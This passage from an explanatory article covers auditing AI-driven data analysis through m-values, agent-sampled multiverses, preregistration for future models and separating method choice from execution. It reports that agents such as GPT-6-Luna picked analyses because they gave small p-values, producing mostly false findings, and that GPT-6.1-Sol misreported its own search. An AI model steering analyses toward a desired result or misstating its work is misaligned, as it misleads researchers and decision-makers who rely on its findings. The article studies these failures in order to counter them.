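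m(t₀) = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

The m-value is twice the share of paths with results at or below the reported one or twice the share at or above it, whichever is smaller. The share is doubled so that extreme results in either direction count. If 20 of 1,000 paths give a result at least as high as the reported one, the smaller share is 2% and m = 0.04. A result in the middle of the distribution has an m-value close to 1.

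With 1,000 independent paths, the standard error of that 0.04 is 2 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.009. Paths from the same agent run resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. Miao and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole runs.

The formula looks like the one for a two-sided p-value, but the m-value measures how often another legitimate analysis of the same data would give a result this extreme. A p-value measures how often new data would do so under the same analysis if there were no effect. A study with a very large sample can have a p-value of 0.001, because chance is a poor explanation of its result, and an m-value of 0.02, because hardly any other analysis finds the same thing.

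On the immigration question, the choice of analysis affected the estimates more than sampling noise did. The central 95% of the agents' estimates spanned 4.0 percentage points, while the 95% confidence interval of a single analysis averaged 1.4 points wide. Sampling noise accounts for some of the wider range, since analyses that use fewer countries or years give less precise estimates.

### The Agentic Bootstrap

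Human researchers rarely record the analyses they try and discard, so until recently nobody could sample many paths cheaply. Miao and colleagues use AI agents for this, in a procedure they call the Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing prior beliefs, plus a neutral one. The opposing personas are there to reach analyses that an agent without a stated belief might never try.
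2. Several agents per persona analyse the data, and the system logs every model they fit, including those they don't report.
3. Other agents critique, revise and review each logged model. Only models without major errors stay.
4. The auditor calculates the m-value of the reported result from the remaining models.

For the immigration question, 60 agents fitted about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed. The collection cost about $100, or $1.68 per agent, and it can be used for every published claim on that question.

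Miao and colleagues calculated the m-value for 897 results that 42 human teams had reported. If these results were random draws from the agents' distribution, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did, and 1.8% were below 0.01. One team reported an effect with a z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03, which means that about 1.5% of the agents' models gave a z-statistic that low.

Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05. This mostly restates the finding that 13.5% of all human results had an m-value that low. Such a result needed a z-statistic below −5.3 or above 2.9, so it was always significant. About a third of the human results were significant, and 40% of a third is about 13.5%. The 40% is fairly compared with the 16.7% of the agents' significant results that had an m-value below 0.05. Significant human results were therefore 2.4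 times as likely to be this extreme.

Miao and colleagues consider this excess consistent with substantial selective reporting, but there are other possible explanations. A repair step corrected faulty standard errors in the agents' models, whereas the human z-statistics were used as reported. If some human teams underestimated their standard errors, their z-statistics would be extreme even if their estimates were typical. Human teams may also prefer different analyses than the agents do. About 80% of the human results came from a type of statistical model that the agents also used, but two analyses of the same type can differ in their outcomes, countries and controls.

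### What the m-value misses

A small m-value shows that a result is unusual among the sampled paths, not that the analyst made an error or wanted that result. Suppose 99 of 100 analyses of the kidney stone data pooled all the patients and one compared patients with similar stones. That one would have an m-value of 0.02, but only it would answer the patient's question. A review could remove the pooled analyses, but only if the reviewers recognised the problem.

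Legitimate methods can disagree even when an answer has a large m-value. On the immigration question, z-statistics of −5 and 2.8 both have m-values above 0.05, although they support opposite conclusions. When methods disagree this widely, almost any answer counts as typical, so the auditor also needs the answer range.

A result can be typical even when it influenced the agent's choice of analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues compared the analysis that GPT-6-Luna had chosen for the pro-immigration think tank with 811 analyses from 60 runs under pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral prompts. About 12% of the 811 had a z-statistic at least as negative, which gave an unremarkable m-value of 0.23. Yet their reruns had shown that the agent picked this analysis far more often when it gave a small p-value.

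The choice of personas also affects the m-value. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could fill the negative tail of the distribution, making a negative result look typical even with the same data and analysis. Opposing personas don't widen the search if the model ignores them, as the newer models Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna did.

Even with well-chosen personas, the sampled paths share the tendencies of the model that produced them and the limits of its instructions. Balaji and colleagues note that the agents had to vary their analyses along seven axes fixed in advance, such as the outcome and the control variables.

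Miao and colleagues reply that a second model gave closely matching values. When they rebuilt the collection with OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5.4, the two sets of m-values for the human results had a rank correlation of 0.93. This correlation is weaker support than it appears, because any two collections with a similar centre will rank a z-statistic of −12 as more extreme than −8, and −8 as more extreme than −4.

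The two collections also agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the results. The original collection flagged 13.5% of the results as below 0.05, and if both had flagged that share at random, they would have agreed on about 77%. But they still disagreed on 7%, so if the second collection also flagged 13.5%, about a quarter of the flags from each would be missing from the other. An auditor should therefore not read much into an m-value close to 0.05.

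### Rerunning the choice on different data

Gunsilius and colleagues propose an alternative that does not depend on personas. They rerun the agent on random subsets of the data, as they did for the think tank, and use its choices to correct the p-value. The correction multiplies the reported p-value by

λ = P(agent picks this analysis, given a p-value at least this small) / P(agent picks this analysis)

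The reported p-value for the think tank analysis was 0.0123. In the reruns, the agent picked the analysis on 15.8% of the subsets with a p-value that small and on 6.4% of the others. If there were no effect, p-values that small would occur 1.23% of the time, so the agent would pick the analysis on about 0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4% = 6.5% of datasets. This gives λ = 15.8 / 6.5, or about 2.4, and a corrected p-value of about 0.03, which is still significant but less clearly so.

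In the simulated employment trial, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. But it took 640 reruns for each dataset, and on 19 of the 99 datasets the agent never picked its original analysis again, which left nothing to estimate λ from.

Asking the agent to correct for its own search takes less compute than rerunning it, but is unreliable. On the minimum wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted the 26 analyses it had run and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70 to allow for them, whereas the correction from reruns gave 0.053. On random subsets of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. The count also leaves out analyses that the agent would have run if the early results had looked different.

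An auditor can adapt the idea to a question without a dataset by changing the figures in the prompt. In the project example, the auditor could swap the two rates, so that the firm finished 60 of 100 projects on time and the team 6 of 20. Suppose the model uses the team's record in 80% of runs with the original rates and 30% with the swapped ones. The sizes of the records and their relevance to the project haven't changed, so the model's choice must depend on the rates themselves, whatever its reason for preferring a high one.

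### Reporting the answer by method

The m-value requires many paths. If the reported result is one of K paths, its m-value can't be lower than 2/K, so an auditor with the four methods from the project example could never get an m-value below 0.5. The formula also fails for yes-or-no answers because of ties. If 60% of methods recommend approval and the model does too, it gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is not a probability.

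With a short list, the auditor can instead ask for the answer under each method and report them all. Each method needs its own conversation, so that the result of one can't influence how the model applies the next. The prompts should give the same facts and leave out the original answer. Several runs per method show how much the answer varies when the method stays the same. The results might look like this (again invented):

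| Method the model had to use | Average estimate over 20 runs | Runs that recommended approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's record | 30% | 0 |
| Firm's record for projects of similar size | 40% | 0 |
| Team's record, pulled towards the firm's | 47% | 4 |
| Team's record | 60% | 20 |

The third row shows that a method can contain further choices. Sixteen runs added 20 imaginary projects at the firm's rate to the team's real ones and got 45%. The other four added only five and got (12 + 1.5) / 25 = 54%, which leads to approval. An auditor who finds such variation can split the method into two rows.

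Gao and Xiao's *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) is a large-scale example of this kind of reporting. Their AI agents re-estimated the main claims of 324 finance papers, typically in 192 ways each. For the 306 claims that reported an effect in a particular direction, on average 25% of the analyses gave an effect in the published direction with a p-value below 0.10.

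The other 75% included two kinds of result. On average, 43% of all analyses had the published sign but a larger p-value, and 31% had the opposite sign. A report should list these separately, because finding no clear answer is different from finding the opposite answer. The 25% also partly reflects imperfect reconstruction. The agents had to rebuild the data for most papers, and they reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. Claims they could reproduce held up in 41% of analyses on average, compared with 14% for the rest.

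Gao and Xiao also looked for single choices that decide a result. For 16% of the claims, they found a choice with one option under which at least half of the analyses supported the claim and another under which 10% or fewer did. Naming that choice is probably more useful to a reader than any overall percentage. A manager who learns that the advice depends on whether the analysis uses the team's unadjusted record can think about that record.

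An answer should not have to survive every method. Gao and Xiao warn that even a real effect may stop being significant when a method makes the estimate noisier or answers a slightly different question. They add that authors who face such a demand may leave out the checks that fail.

### Why an average doesn't settle it

Averaging the results in the table can mislead, because the mean depends on how many variants of each approach are included. The four methods for the project give 30%, 40%, 45% and 60%, with a mean of about 44%, so the manager would reject the project. If someone adds the team's record over the last two years (65%) and its record under its current leader (70%), the mean rises to about 52%, and the manager would approve it. Both additions are defensible, but they are variants of an approach already in the table, and counting each separately triples that approach's weight.

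Averaging over the model's own runs has a different fault. It preserves the model's preference for one record, which the auditor wanted to examine. If the model uses the team's record on 80% of runs and the firm's on 20%, the average estimate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. Giving the two records equal weight produces 45%.

*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) treats the analyses as a finite set that the researcher has chosen, so it does not need to assume that they are a random sample of possible analyses or that the frequency of a result among them is a probability. The m-value does need a probability distribution over paths, so Miao and colleagues require users to declare the one they used.

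An average of several methods' answers is easier to defend when the weights are based on evidence from other cases. A firm could test each method on 200 past projects and give more weight to the methods that forecast best. It should do this before anyone calculates the rates for the new project.

Comparing more methods does not remove the problem. According to *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), there is no "correct" multiverse (the set of alternative analyses to compare), and too many poorly justified alternatives can hide a meaningful effect. Sets built by AI could also help people who want a particular result by giving them more results to pick from.

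### Fixing the method before anyone sees the results

All these comparisons happen after the model has answered, and whoever runs them can still choose which ones to report. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) makes this objection to robustness checks in general. Stable results across a hand-picked set of analyses do not limit the error across the analyses left out.

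Committing to a method in advance avoids this problem and can also make real effects easier to find. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a moderate true effect to their simulated trial, a test specified in advance detected it in 79% of datasets, while the analysis the agent chose, with the p-value corrected afterwards, detected an effect in 50%.

Scientists can commit to a method in advance by preregistering a study, which means publishing their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect the data. This works because nobody can try out analyses on data that don't exist yet. It fails when the data come from a language model that is already available. A researcher who uses a model to label texts can try twenty prompts in an afternoon, keep the one that gives the desired result, and then preregister it as if they had never tried the others.

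Thomas and colleagues therefore propose committing before the model exists:

1. Develop the whole procedure on current models.
2. Publish it, together with the rules for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the release of the first eligible model.
4. Run the published procedure on that model and report the result.

The published plan has to specify the prompts, the settings, what counts as a valid output, the statistical test and what to do if the new model doesn't follow the format. The eligibility rules need to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies.

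To test the idea, the researchers used two tasks with no real effect. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, though presumably none were. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 prompts and settings on 20 models. Whenever a combination produced a false effect, they checked whether the same prompt and settings also produced one on the next model released.

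The false effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) on the reviews and in 32 of 44 (72.7%) on the diaries. The researchers also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the last model before the preregistration, six failed to do so on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model afterwards.

The diary figure is close to what luck would produce. The researchers counted a false effect whenever a model picked the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would do so about 31% of the time, so about 69% of combinations found by luck would fail at the next attempt. The protocol is partly meant to remove the benefit of lucky searches, so this isn't a flaw in it, but we can learn little from the diary task about prompts that reliably push models towards one answer. The review task is more informative. When Claude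 Sonnet 4.6 judged reviews in batches of ten, it called 13 of 100 AI-generated, while the next model, given the same prompt, called none AI-generated.

Waiting for a newer model without committing to a procedure gives less protection. Four of the six models released after the preregistration still produced a false effect under at least one of the 11 combinations, so a researcher who searched the combinations again could have found one. The wait is also short, with a median of about ten days for someone starting on a random day in the study period.

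The protocol fixes what the researcher does, but a reasoning model can still choose a method within its trace. If the preregistered prompt is "Should we approve this project?", the model can still choose which record to use. To prevent this, the plan has to specify the record, any adjustment to it and the threshold for approval.

Fixing the method in advance helps only if the person or model choosing it doesn't yet know which answer each method favors. Otherwise, a keen manager who knows that the team's record gives 60% can commit to using that record months ahead.

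### Fixing the quantity to estimate

A weaker commitment is to fix the question in advance but leave the method open. This would settle the kidney stone case, because the pooled comparison doesn't answer the patient's question.

Fixing part of the method in advance did not remove the gap between personas in the immigration experiment. Miao and colleagues told every agent to estimate how the share of foreign-born residents affects a combined score for support for welfare, so the agents could no longer choose between stocks and flows of immigrants or among six outcomes. Agents with opposite beliefs still reported different estimates, since they could choose the countries, years, control variables and statistical method.

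The project example has the same limit. Asking for "the chance that this team finishes this project on time" rules out an answer about the average team, but the 30%, 45% and 60% could all be estimates of this team's chance.

### Separating the choice from the execution

Another safeguard is to have one model choose the method and another carry it out. The first can't base its choice on results it hasn't seen, and the second has less reason to depart from the method if it isn't told which answer the user hopes for.

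*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version, called factored decomposition, that was aimed at a related problem. A model from the Claude 1.3 generation split a question into subquestions and answered each in a separate conversation that did not include the original question. It then received the original question with all the subanswers and gave a final answer. For example, to decide whether Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch, it answered separate questions about his breed, the size of that breed and the size of a pouch.

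When the prompt contained a biasing feature, such as a suggested answer from the user, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points with an ordinary chain of thought and by 3.6 points with factored decomposition. It fell by 16.0 points when the model wrote the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single conversation, so the protection seems to come from answering the subquestions in separate conversations rather than from the format. Without any biasing feature, factored decomposition was less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought (81.8% compared with 86.0%).

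This arrangement doesn't protect the choice of method from bias, because the model that writes the subquestions sees the full question, including anything that might bias it. Given the manager's enthusiastic message, it could write the subquestion "How often has this team finished on time?" and none about the firm. The model would then answer that subquestion without bias in the separate conversation, but the final answer would still be 60%.

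Gao and Xiao separated the choice of method from the results more directly. The agents that rebuilt a paper's data could not run any analysis of the effect under study. A separate agent then rated every option as valid, questionable or invalid, combined the acceptable ones, and fixed the method for calculating p-values. Another agent estimated the alternatives only after these steps. The rating agent rejected 21% of about 69,000 options, sometimes including the paper's own.

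The barrier was incomplete because the agents that listed the options had read the paper and the attempt to reproduce its main estimate. They therefore knew the published result and one other result, but not what the alternatives would give. Gao and Xiao did not compare their system with one in which a single agent chose and ran the analyses, so their study shows that the separation is workable but not how much steering it prevents.

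A manager can use a small version of this for a single decision:

1. Give one model the question and a description of the available records, including their size, age and the kinds of project they cover. Leave out the on-time rates and the manager's opinion. Ask it to choose a method, give a reason that favours it over the others, and state the threshold for approval.
2. Save that answer.
3. Give the chosen method and the counts to a second model in a new conversation, and ask it only to carry out the calculation.
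4. If the second model finds a fault that nobody could have seen without the figures, such as missing entries, record the change of method and the result under both versions.

The description in step 1 should not give away the result, as a phrase like "this team's excellent record" would. Even a neutral description won't remove a fixed habit, such as always choosing the narrowest group. The choosing model may also guess that a team proposed for a project probably has a good record. The auditor can check for this by asking the model to predict the rates before seeing them, and can still report the answers from the other methods alongside the one from the chosen method.
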